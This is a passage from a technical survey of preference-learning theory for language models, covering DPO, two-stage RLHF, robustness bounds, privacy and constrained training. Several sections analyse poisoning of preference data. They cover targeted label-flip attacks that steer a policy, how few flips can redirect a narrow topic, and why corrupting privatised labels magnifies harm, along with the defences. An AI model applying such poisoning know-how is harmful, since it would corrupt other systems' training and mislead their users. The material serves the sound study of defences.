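This theorem doesn't show that the corrections help, because its choice of λ makes them all zero. It sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the likelihood over comparisons but sums the corrections. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1 in the formula above, where log(1/λ − 1) is then minus infinity, so the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood. Bukharin and colleagues report that their method outperformed standard training in experiments on robotic control, dialogue and summarisation, where they could tune λ.

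Zhou, Wu and Orabona reach a similar conclusion for linear rewards. If no labels have been privatised, their estimator is also ordinary maximum likelihood, and its error on the dataset's pairs is of order √α plus √(d/n), times a saturation factor. They carry this through to the policy. For pessimistic two-stage RLHF, the part of the shortfall in expected reward that doesn't shrink with n is of order

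√(d · κ · α) · (e^B + 2 + e^(−B)),

where B is the largest possible reward gap. The *relative condition number* κ measures single-policy coverage by how much more the wanted policy's features vary than the dataset's, much like the measure in the analysis of on-policy DPO. DPO has a similar bound that needs all-policy coverage.

In practice, these bounds are useful only when very few labels are corrupted. If reward gaps are at most 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 4,096 features and κ = 1, the expression above stays below 1 only if α is under about 0.001%, or nine labels in a million.

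### Square χPO

Both estimators with a full policy guarantee assume linear rewards. *Square χPO* extends the theory to any class of policies that contains the optimum, by changing one line of χ²-preference optimisation. The change replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Like ROPO's bounded term, the squared loss can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from any one false label. If a policy gives the recorded winner a 0.1% chance of winning, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and the squared loss is 0.998.

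With Huber contamination, the shortfall in expected reward is at most of order

√C · (√(log|Π|/n) + √α),

times a factor of at least e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R. Here C is the coverage of the policy one wants to match, and Π is the class of policies. With C = 2.3 and R = 1, the part that depends on α falls below 1 when α is under about 0.8%, ignoring constants. The same paper gives a repeated version of the algorithm for Nash learning, with a duality gap that also depends on √α.

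| Work | Model class | Corruption | Coverage | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | linear reward | labels and responses, after seeing the data | every feature direction | nearly α |
| Mandal and colleagues | linear reward | same | relative condition number | α^(1/4) |
| Mandal and colleagues | linear reward | same | generalised coverage ratio | √α |
| Bukharin and colleagues | one reward per response | s shifted reward gaps | dataset's own pairs only | √(s/n), for the reward |
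| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, RLHF | linear reward | labels, after seeing the data | single-policy | √α |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, RLHF | linear reward | same | every feature direction | α |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, DPO | log-linear policy | same | all-policy | √α |
| *Square χPO* | any class containing the optimum | Huber, labels only | single-policy | √α |

The table leaves out factors for the number of features d, the coverage and the range of rewards. The two rows that require coverage of every feature direction have the best dependence on α, but their bounds divide by ξ, the smallest amount by which the features vary in any direction. Since ξ is at most 1/d, dividing by it multiplies the bound by at least d. Even with ideal coverage, α/ξ is smaller than √(dα) only if α is below 1/d, which is 0.024% for 4,096 features.

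Zhou, Wu and Orabona argue that the proof of the bound in the first row contains an error and that the correct bound needs the saturation factor. The July 2026 revision by Mandal and colleagues still states the bound without that factor.

### Whether the square root is necessary

The difference between α and √α is large when α is small. At α = 0.01%, √α is 1%, a hundred times as much.

Concentrated attacks can produce an error of this size. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the reference policy gives an unusual response 1% of the time and an ordinary response otherwise, and that on all other prompts there is nothing to improve. Only 0.02% of the dataset's comparisons are between the unusual response and the ordinary one. An adversary who sees the data and can alter 0.02% of the labels can choose the label on every such comparison, so nobody can tell from the data whether the unusual response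 has a reward 1 higher or 1 lower than the ordinary one. Any method must lose at least 0.005 in average reward in one of these cases.

Now suppose both 1% figures are 0.1% instead. The adversary needs to corrupt only a hundredth as many labels, but the loss falls only to a tenth, 0.0005, so the loss is proportional to √α. The optimal policy's coverage C is at most 2 throughout, so if coverage has to hold only on average, no method can improve on √α against strong corruption.

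This argument doesn't settle the question for the bounds in the table. In the example, the relative condition number κ rises from about 50 to about 500, so the argument has little bearing on problems where κ is fixed. As of May 2025, the lower bound that Zhou, Wu and Orabona cited for that setting was only of order α, which left open whether a better guarantee than theirs was possible.

Under Huber contamination, the adversary can't concentrate in this way, because no pair's win rate can move by more than α. An error of α in every win rate gives a mean squared error of α², so a final error proportional to α looks achievable. *Square χPO* also conjectures this but does not prove it.

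### Why the order of privatising and corrupting matters

A preference can reveal something private, such as an annotator's politics or appetite for financial risk. *Local differential privacy* protects annotators by randomising each label before the developer sees it. Under *randomised response*, the standard method, a label flips with probability 1/(1 + e^ε_priv), where a smaller ε_priv gives more privacy. At ε_priv = 1, the probability is 27%.

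The developer knows this flip rate, so training can correct for it as robust DPO does, by multiplying deviations from an even split by

c = (e^ε_priv + 1)/(e^ε_priv − 1).

Here c is 1.1 at ε_priv = 3, 2.2 at ε_priv = 1 and 20 at ε_priv = 0.1. As with other random flips, n must grow by a factor of c² to keep the same guarantee.

Suppose an adversary can take away five percentage points of A's wins, and ε_priv = 1. The result depends on when this happens.

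- If corruption comes first, A's win rate falls from 73% to 68%. Randomised response moves it to 58%, and the correction restores it to 68%.
- If privatisation comes first, A's win rate falls from 73% to 61%. The adversary reduces it to 56%, and the correction turns this into 62%.

Randomised response shrinks the effect of labels corrupted before it is applied, and the later correction for the added noise only restores that effect to its original size. If labels are corrupted after randomisation, their effect hasn't been shrunk, so the correction magnifies it. An adversary who breaks into the database of privatised labels can therefore do more harm than one who bribes annotators to corrupt the same number of labels.

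Zhou, Wu and Orabona prove upper bounds in which the error from corruption is c times larger when labels are privatised before they are corrupted, rather than after. For *Square χPO* under Huber contamination, the factor is √c. A similar gap is known to be unavoidable in the simpler problem of estimating an average.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona also tested this with GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons of financial advice, where the safer option was always preferred. Robust DPO did better when corruption came before privatisation than when it came after, and the difference grew as privacy became stricter.

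If annotators trust the developer with their raw labels, the developer can instead use *central differential privacy*, which requires only that the trained policy reveal little about any one comparison. *Square χPO* has a version for this setting in which the errors from privacy and corruption add up, but it must sample from the entire class of policies and isn't practical to run.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

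None of these methods was designed for DPO under a targeted attack, in which an adversary flips labels to push the model towards a particular policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for log-linear policies, π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x, y)).

Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let z be the DPO margin. The gradient of the DPO loss for this comparison is −β(1 − σ(z))v. After a flip, it is βσ(z)v. The difference is

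βv,

which doesn't depend on θ. A flip therefore changes the gradient by the same amount at every step of training. The length of this change, s = β‖v‖, is also the same whichever response the label favours. A developer can calculate it for every comparison before training, even if some labels are already false.

*Trim-K* removes the K comparisons with the highest values of s, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It does not try to find the false labels. A softer version keeps the high-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight.

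The guarantee compares the gradient after trimming with the gradient that all N comparisons would give if none were flipped. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the sorted scores. For any set of at most K flips, the difference is at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K·s_{K+1})/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N − K).

The first fraction accounts for the clean information that trimming discards, and the second for flips among the remaining comparisons. If the two fractions sum to Δ, the trained θ stays within Δ/μ of the value clean DPO would reach after the same number of steps, where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in the region where training occurs. This bound holds however long training runs. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most (Δ/μ)²/2.

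The bound for undefended DPO is simpler. Each flip shifts the average gradient by its score divided by N, so K flips shift it by at most

(s₁ + … + s_K)/N.

The bound for Trim-K contains the same sum plus two more terms, so it is never smaller than the bound without a defence. For example, if ten of 100 comparisons have a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0.2, then with K = 10 the bound is 0.10 without a defence and 0.14 with trimming. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods.

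Trimming may still help, because the first fraction often greatly overstates the effect of discarding comparisons. If the removed comparisons carry the same information as the rest, discarding them changes little, and only the second fraction remains, which is 0.02 in this example. A developer can't confirm this without clean labels.

The curvature μ weakens the guarantee further. With a vector of 384 features whose length is at most 1, and β = 1, μ is at most 1/384 if the comparisons vary in every direction, so the bound on θ is at least 384 times Δ.

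### How trimming performed

In what they describe as a stress test, Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the policy that DPO learned from clean labels, over sets of 100 candidate responses. In the table, "regularised" means that training also penalised the squared distance between θ and the reference policy's parameters.

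| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on highest scores | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the flips fell on the highest scores, but in that test it removed exactly the flipped comparisons. The targeted adversary flipped different comparisons, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Trim-K then did worse than DPO with no defence. Most of the improvement in that column came from regularisation, and trimming reduced the divergence by a further 9%.

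Robust DPO had the best result for random flips and the worst for targeted ones, where its correction magnified the adversary's signal. WDPO, designed for shifted preferences, had the lowest divergence from the clean policy under the targeted attack, but its divergence was almost as high when no labels were flipped.

The defences look less useful against smaller attacks, which may be more realistic. On three datasets with 5% of labels flipped by a targeted attack, every regularised method was further from the clean policy than undefended DPO. On the Reddit data, for example, the divergence from the clean policy, measured over two candidate responses, was 0.030 for regularised Trim-K and 0.015 for DPO. The regularised defences did better than DPO on all three datasets once flips reached 20%.

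The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee doesn't apply if K is too small, and trimming needlessly discards clean data if K is too large. With no flips and K set to 30% of the dataset, Trim-K's divergence in the main test was 0.018 instead of 0. All these figures measure distance from a clean DPO policy, so they don't show whether the responses became worse or harmful.

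### How many altered comparisons can redirect a policy

The constant gradient shift gives a simple lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must flip. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip moves the average gradient over N comparisons by at most 2β/N, so moving it by a distance g takes at least gN/(2β) flips. With 160,000 comparisons and β = 1, a shift of 0.1 takes at least 8,000 flips, or 5% of the dataset.

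Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who adds invented comparisons instead of flipping existing ones, and bound the number needed to make RLHF or DPO learn a policy of the adversary's choice. Yang and colleagues interpret the result to mean that this number may have to be large. They consider flipping the more practical threat because it doesn't require adding many new comparisons.

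A large number for the whole dataset can be falsely reassuring about a narrow topic. In the running example, an adversary has to alter 23 of 100 labels to make A and B tie. If those 100 comparisons are the only ones on their topic in a dataset of 100,000, the 23 labels are only 0.023% of the total. How far an adversary can redirect a policy on one topic depends mainly on how many honest comparisons cover it and how much the model generalises from other topics.

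### Adversarial preferences during online collection

When labels are collected online, a false label can also affect which responses the learner compares next. Early false labels may lead the learner to abandon a good response, after which it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) study dueling bandits in which true preferences are fixed and an adversary corrupts some of the comparison results. Their algorithm doesn't require the number of corrupted results as an input. Its regret increases gradually with the amount of corruption and nearly matches the best possible regret when there is none.

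Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) let the adversary choose new preferences in every round. They measure regret against the response with the highest Borda score over all rounds, and prove that the best achievable regret with k responses over T rounds is of order k^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then falls below ε after about k/ε³ comparisons. With ten responses and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

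This guarantee is about satisfying the adversary's preferences, which suits a service whose users' tastes change unpredictably. If the labels are false, low regret means only that the policy does well according to those false labels, so a developer who fears them needs a guarantee like the one Agarwal and colleagues prove. Both results apply to a fixed list of responses, with no reward model to generalise from one response to another.

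## Testing whether direct preference optimisation reaches the optimum

Even with clean and plentiful comparisons, DPO may not find the KL-regularised optimum π*. DPO never maximises J itself, so theorists often judge it by whether it matches two-stage RLHF, which maximises J for a fitted reward.

### When the two methods agree exactly

Both methods reach π* under these conditions:

- One hidden reward generates every label through the Bradley-Terry model.
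- The number of comparisons is unlimited, and for each prompt they link every response that the reference policy can give to every other.
- The class of policies contains π*, and the class of reward functions contains r.
- Training finds the exact optimum of each objective.

For DPO, the argument starts with a single pair. If A beats B with probability p and the DPO margin is m, the average loss is

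−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m),

which is smallest when σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes the best margin equal to the reward gap. The policy π* has the right margin on every pair at once, so no policy has a lower loss. The links between comparisons then fix all the ratios π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) relative to each other. Since probabilities must sum to one, π* is the only minimiser.

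The conditions don't mention β or the quality of the reference policy, as long as the reference policy gives every relevant response some probability.

### A policy class that is too small

A language model's possible responses vastly outnumber its billions of parameters, so no model can represent every policy. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show what can go wrong, using an example small enough to work by hand.

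A prompt has three responses, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and produces these responses with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces each response with probability 1/3.

Whatever θ is, the worst response's probability lies between those of the other two, so this policy can't represent the true order. Comparisons between the middle and worst responses favour a higher θ, which makes the best response less likely, while comparisons that include the best response favour a lower θ. DPO fits a single θ to all the comparisons, so the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

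The table shows the results for the example with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons. In the skewed dataset, the middle–worst pair occurs ten times as often as each of the other pairs.

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, skewed counts | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

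With equal counts, DPO improves on the reference policy but falls short of two-stage RLHF. With skewed counts, DPO favours the middle response over the best one, and the average reward drops below that of the reference policy. The best and middle responses switch order once the middle–worst pair occurs more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't help.

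Two-stage RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its fitted reward is correct. The policies it optimises over include the reference policy, which has zero KL penalty, so the policy that maximises J must have an average reward at least as high as the reference policy's.

The example also shows that DPO can fail even when the data have the good all-policy coverage it needs. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, so the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds 3 for any policy π.

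### Why the pair counts matter

Like any Bradley-Terry fit, DPO minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities when it can't match the win rates exactly. Frequent pairs count for more in this average.

Geometrically, each reward function is a point with one coordinate per response, and the rewards implied by the available policies form a surface in that space. In the example, the surface is a line. If the true reward lies on the surface, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise, DPO picks the nearest point on the surface, and the counts determine which point is nearest.

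A developer can test whether the policy class is too small, without knowing the true reward, by retraining with DPO and giving more weight to some kinds of pair. If the policy changes by more than random error can explain, either the policy class can't fit the preferences or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. A stable policy is weaker evidence that neither problem exists, because a problem might appear only under other weights.

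In two-stage RLHF, a large β keeps the policy near the reference policy, and only the reward gap between the best and middle responses affects θ in the example. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, middle and worst responses therefore lead to the same policy as rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The second set lies on DPO's line, so DPO would match two-stage RLHF if it ended there. With equal counts, DPO ends close to that point, at 0.43, −0.43 and 0. With the skewed counts, it ends at −0.40, 0.40 and 0, which ranks the middle response above the best.

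### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, *AuxDPO*, adds a correction δ(y) to the reward that the policy implies for each response. The correction absorbs the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. To stop it from also absorbing information that should change the policy, they require

E[δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0,

where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

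In the example, this means the best and middle responses must have the same correction. Adding 1.5 to both turns the rewards 0.5, −0.5 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, which fit every comparison exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons and a large enough β, AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the policy that two-stage RLHF would find.

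The practical version of AuxDPO learns a separate correction for each response in the dataset and replaces the strict requirement with a penalty. A large model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of those responses may well be linearly independent. In that case, only corrections of zero meet the requirement exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Any benefit would then come from enforcing the requirement loosely, which the theorem doesn't cover.

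The experiments still favour AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs | Trained on general chat pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

They also measured how often three models gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 tests, though another DPO variant, IPO, beat it in one. They compared AuxDPO only with DPO and its variants, so the results don't show how close it came to two-stage RLHF. The benchmarks also measure whether answers are correct, rather than how well a policy maximises J.

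### Which method wins when a class is wrong

A reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works through the possible cases, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and measures each policy by J.

| Reward class contains r | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods reach π* |
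| yes | no | two-stage RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| no | yes | DPO reaches π*; two-stage RLHF may not |
| no | no, but the two classes match | both methods do equally well |
| no | no, and one class is larger | either method can win |

The classes match if the reward model can fit exactly the reward functions that the policies imply. Both methods then fit the same reward to the comparisons, and the policy that implies this reward is also the one that maximises J for it. In the three-response example, two-stage RLHF did better because its reward model could represent all three rewards. With a reward model restricted to DPO's line, two-stage RLHF would have reached the same policies as DPO, including the reversal.

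The opposite case uses the earlier reward model that responds only to length and gives A and B equal rewards. With β = 0.5, two-stage RLHF returns the reference policy, which gives A 20% of the time, while DPO with a flexible policy reaches the optimum, giving A 65% of the time.

Collecting new comparisons during training, as online DPO does, sometimes helps. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can outperform both two-stage RLHF and standard DPO when the reward and policy classes match but are both misspecified, because it fits the rewards most closely on the responses the current policy is most likely to produce. But when only the policy class is too small, online DPO still does worse than two-stage RLHF on some problems.

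It isn't obvious which case is most common. Reward models are often smaller than policies, which suggests that the reward class is more likely to be too small. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be too small, because rewards are often simpler than policies. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists.

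### When the reward is simpler than the policy

This difference can also affect how many comparisons each method needs, even if both classes are correct. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens. The reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, plus one feature of the complete response. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in n, they prove that

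- a reward model can reduce its estimation error to √(k · log d/n) with a practical algorithm,
- DPO's estimation error is at least d/n.

DPO can't take advantage of the simple reward because the probability of the first token must account for every second token that might follow. This requires averaging over the reference policy's continuations, and that average can depend on all d features.

With d = 4,096, k = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the expressions are about 0.09 for the reward model and 0.41 for DPO. However, DPO's expression, d/n, shrinks faster as n grows. Beyond about 200,000 comparisons it is the smaller of the two, so these bounds no longer show that the reward model is better. A much slower algorithm, which searches over sets of k features, reduces the reward model's error to k · log(d)/n and so keeps its advantage at any n. The proof also assumes that both methods are given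 the weights for the second token.

In a test with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did better than DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer. This agrees with the theorem, although Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models.

In an earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compared two-stage RLHF with DPO for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. They measured suboptimality by expected reward without the KL penalty, so both methods lose something by training with it. The remaining error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, leaving out coverage and logarithmic factors.

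By these formulas, DPO has the smaller error once n exceeds d_P²/(β² · d_R). With d_P = d_R = 4,096 features and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 410,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage RLHF does better with little data or a simple reward, and that DPO does better with a lot of data.

The conclusion about simple rewards seems sound, but the one about large datasets is doubtful. If the reward and the policy use the same features, both methods can return the same policy from the same dataset, as they did for the sample in which A won 66 of 100 comparisons. When they do, their errors shrink at the same rate. Theorems for fixed datasets also prove the faster 1/n rate on J for methods that fit a reward first. DPO's apparent advantage probably comes from the analysis.

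Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that isn't linear. If the best linear reward is off by up to ε_app, the bound for two-stage RLHF increases by 2ε_app, however many comparisons there are. DPO can avoid this constant error if β shrinks like 1/√n and the best log-linear policy stays close to the true optimum. This agrees with the result for the case where only the reward class is wrong.

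### A poor reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if π* gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

The condition fails if the reference policy strongly favours the worse response and β is large. According to their theorem, DPO and two-stage RLHF then optimise different objectives.

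We can test the claim on the running example with β = 1. The left-hand side of the condition is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails. The KL-regularised optimum, π*, gives A with probability 0.40, although A is the better response. With unlimited comparisons, A wins 73% of the time and the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of 1. A policy with this margin has log(π(A)/π(B)) = −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, so it also gives A with probability 0.40. DPO therefore reaches π* in this example, without the claimed difference.

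The error is in the argument that the condition is necessary. It starts from π* and concludes that making the preferred response slightly more likely lowers the DPO loss, but it includes only the comparisons that the preferred response won. In the example, B wins the other 27%, and the loss on those comparisons rises. The two effects cancel exactly at π*, so a small change in either direction does not lower the loss. This step also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If the step were valid, the methods would disagree at β = 0.5 too, where they agree according to the theorem.

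In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response π* favours. They add that the DPO loss always pushes the policy towards the recorded winner. That is true of a single comparison. It becomes a problem when each pair has only one recorded winner, and a good reference policy doesn't prevent it.

Their paper correctly points out that the KL-regularised optimum can favour the worse response. In the running example, A is the more likely response only when β is below 0.72. Developers can miss this problem because the statistic they often report is the share of comparisons with a positive DPO margin. At β = 1 the margin in favour of A is positive, yet the policy gives B more often.

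Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The term from the reward averaged 0.20, while the log-probability differences under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 47. The probability of an exact response depends heavily on its length. If each token has a probability of one half, 100 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 69, whatever the quality of the answer. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that the optimal policy gives bad answers 45.5% of the time.

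The average of 0.20 also corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response would then win 50.5% of comparisons. The reward scores may therefore be on the wrong scale for this calculation, and a wider scale would reduce the failure rate.

The paper's point that gradients can be weak is also correct. DPO multiplies the gradient for each comparison by 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin. This multiplier starts at 0.5 because the policy starts as the reference policy. If the reference policy's log-probability for the winner is 47 lower than for the loser, the margin has to reach 4.7 at β = 0.1 before the policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. By then the multiplier has fallen to 0.009. Such a small multiplier can slow training a great deal, although it doesn't change where the loss is smallest.

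The proposed remedy, *constrained preference optimisation* (CPO), adds a reward for giving recorded winners more probability than recorded losers. In practice, it subtracts

γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

from the DPO margin inside the loss, so the policy needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. Yang and colleagues derive a threshold for γ above which every preferred response should become the more likely one. In the running example with β = 1, the threshold is 0.062. But their derivation treats the better response as the winner every time, while under the Bradley-Terry model B also wins some comparisons and benefits from the same term. With these labels, A becomes the more likely response only when γ exceeds about 0.105.

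The formula also needs adjustment for long responses. The experiments use γ = 0.25. At that value, the term would exceed 10^29 for a 100-token response in which each token has a probability of one half. The implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

After adjustment for length, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 25.1%. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues made the reference policy worse by training it on rejected responses from part of the dataset.

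| Share of data used to worsen the reference policy | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These results suggest that CPO is useful when the reference policy is poor. They don't show that DPO failed to reach π*, which is itself a poor target in that case. CPO is designed to reach a different target, and a developer can also change DPO's target by lowering β.

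Another argument against using π* as the target, besides CPO's, applies when the reference policy is already good. Suppose people prefer A 73% of the time and the reference policy gives A 73% of the time. With β = 1, both DPO and two-stage RLHF raise the probability of A to 88%. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO's can bring the policy closer to people's preferences on some prompts without moving it away from them on prompts where it already matches them. They propose a different loss that can.

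### Pairs with only one recorded winner

Many datasets label each pair only once, so the earlier problem of five wins out of five arises on every pair. If the policy can fit each pair separately, training widens the margin without limit.

As Hu and colleagues point out, the reference policy then doesn't affect the solution at any value of β. In the running example, DPO approaches a policy that always gives A, whether β is 0.1 or 10. Adding more pairs helps only if they share features with the existing ones, because then an upset on one pair can limit the margin on another.

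Two-stage RLHF has the same problem if its reward model can fit every pair separately. Its advantage is that the developer can limit how closely the reward model fits the data, then fully maximise J for the resulting reward. The KL penalty still has its intended effect in this second stage. DPO combines fitting the labels and staying near the reference policy in one step.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the variant that Gopalan and colleagues tested, avoids infinite margins with a squared loss. For each comparison, it aims for

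log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) = 1/(2β).

IPO keeps the policy regularised towards the reference policy even when each pair has only one label. But with unlimited comparisons, it maximises a win rate minus the KL penalty, so its optimum, like that of Nash learning, differs from π*.

In practice, developers keep DPO's margins finite by stopping training early or using weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Hu and colleagues prove that such limits can break the equivalence with two-stage RLHF. The DPO derivation finds the best policy among all possible policies, then rewrites the reward in terms of it. If training can reach only some policies, the one with the lowest DPO loss may not have the highest J among them. The three-response policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case of this.

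To test this, they gave both methods the correct preferences for three responses and added the same penalty to both objectives. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved further apart as it increased. A developer who uses early stopping to control overfitting therefore can't cite the equivalence theorem for the result.

*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) responds by rederiving the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation problem that doesn't involve RLHF. This derivation remains valid when training is restricted, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy is close to π*. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes objectives that don't use an implied reward.

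### How both responses' probabilities can fall

Researchers have often found that DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this *likelihood underdetermination*.

Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser 10% of the time each, β is 0.5 and the correct margin is 1. The winner must then be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 40% and 5.4% meet this requirement, and so do probabilities of 5% and 0.7%. A policy with the second pair has the same DPO loss as one with the first, even though 94% of the time it gives responses that nobody compared.

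This doesn't contradict the equivalence result, which requires comparisons to link every possible response, a condition no real dataset comes close to meeting. Two-stage RLHF also lacks comparisons for most responses, but its policy generates such responses during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies to them. If the reward model scored all the other responses the same as the loser, the policy would produce the winner 45% of the time.

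The winner's probability can fall even when training works correctly. In the three-response example, the middle response usually beats the worst one, yet two-stage RLHF correctly reduces the middle response's probability from 33% to 9%, because that probability goes to a better response. To tell whether a fall is a fault, a developer has to look at which responses became more likely.

Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to one part of the DPO loss. For a pair in which A wins with probability p, the average loss equals

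½ · [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)] − (p − ½) · m.

Only the last term depends on the labels, and it favours a wider margin for the response that wins more often. The part in square brackets is smallest at m = 0, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Because this part doesn't involve any labels, training could apply it to every possible pair of responses, but standard DPO applies it only to the pairs in the dataset.

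If the pull towards the reference policy applies to all responses and an optimum exists, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the same constant for every unlabelled response. The ratio is higher than this constant for responses that win more than half their comparisons and lower for those that win less than half. Because the ratios average one under the reference policy, with a single labelled pair the winner's probability must rise above its reference value and the loser's must fall below its own.

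Computing this for every possible response is impossible, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled ones as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. Their method, PRO, needs no extra sampling and still determines the probability of each labelled response. It also fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses, though not how that total is divided among them, so training can't keep moving probability to them. An optimum exists only if the developer chooses a suitable weight for the pull towards the reference policy. In their experiments, PRO reduced the fall in probabilities and performed at least as well as DPO.

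## Meeting an explicit constraint learned from comparisons

A developer may want a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping another quantity, such as the expected harm of its responses, within a stated limit. A KL penalty can't enforce such a limit, because it only keeps the policy near the reference policy, which may itself exceed the limit. In the running example, the KL-regularised optimum gives A at least 20% of the time for every β, because the reference policy already does so and A has the higher reward. If A is harmful and the limit allows it only 10% of the time, no β meets the limit.

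*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual approach, which is also called safe RLHF. Annotators compare each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins the helpfulness comparison, but a refusal is less harmful. The helpfulness comparisons determine a reward r, and the harm comparisons determine a *cost* c, which is higher for more harmful responses. Both kinds of comparison follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the form most later papers use, training then looks for the constrained optimum, the policy with the highest J among those whose expected cost is within the limit.

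Asking annotators about helpfulness and harm separately also made their labels more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of harm comparisons, but on only 62% when they gave one overall preference. After three rounds of training, people judged 2.45% of the policy's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model. Dai and colleagues did not prove anything about how close the policy came to the constrained optimum.

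### Where the zero of the cost scale comes from

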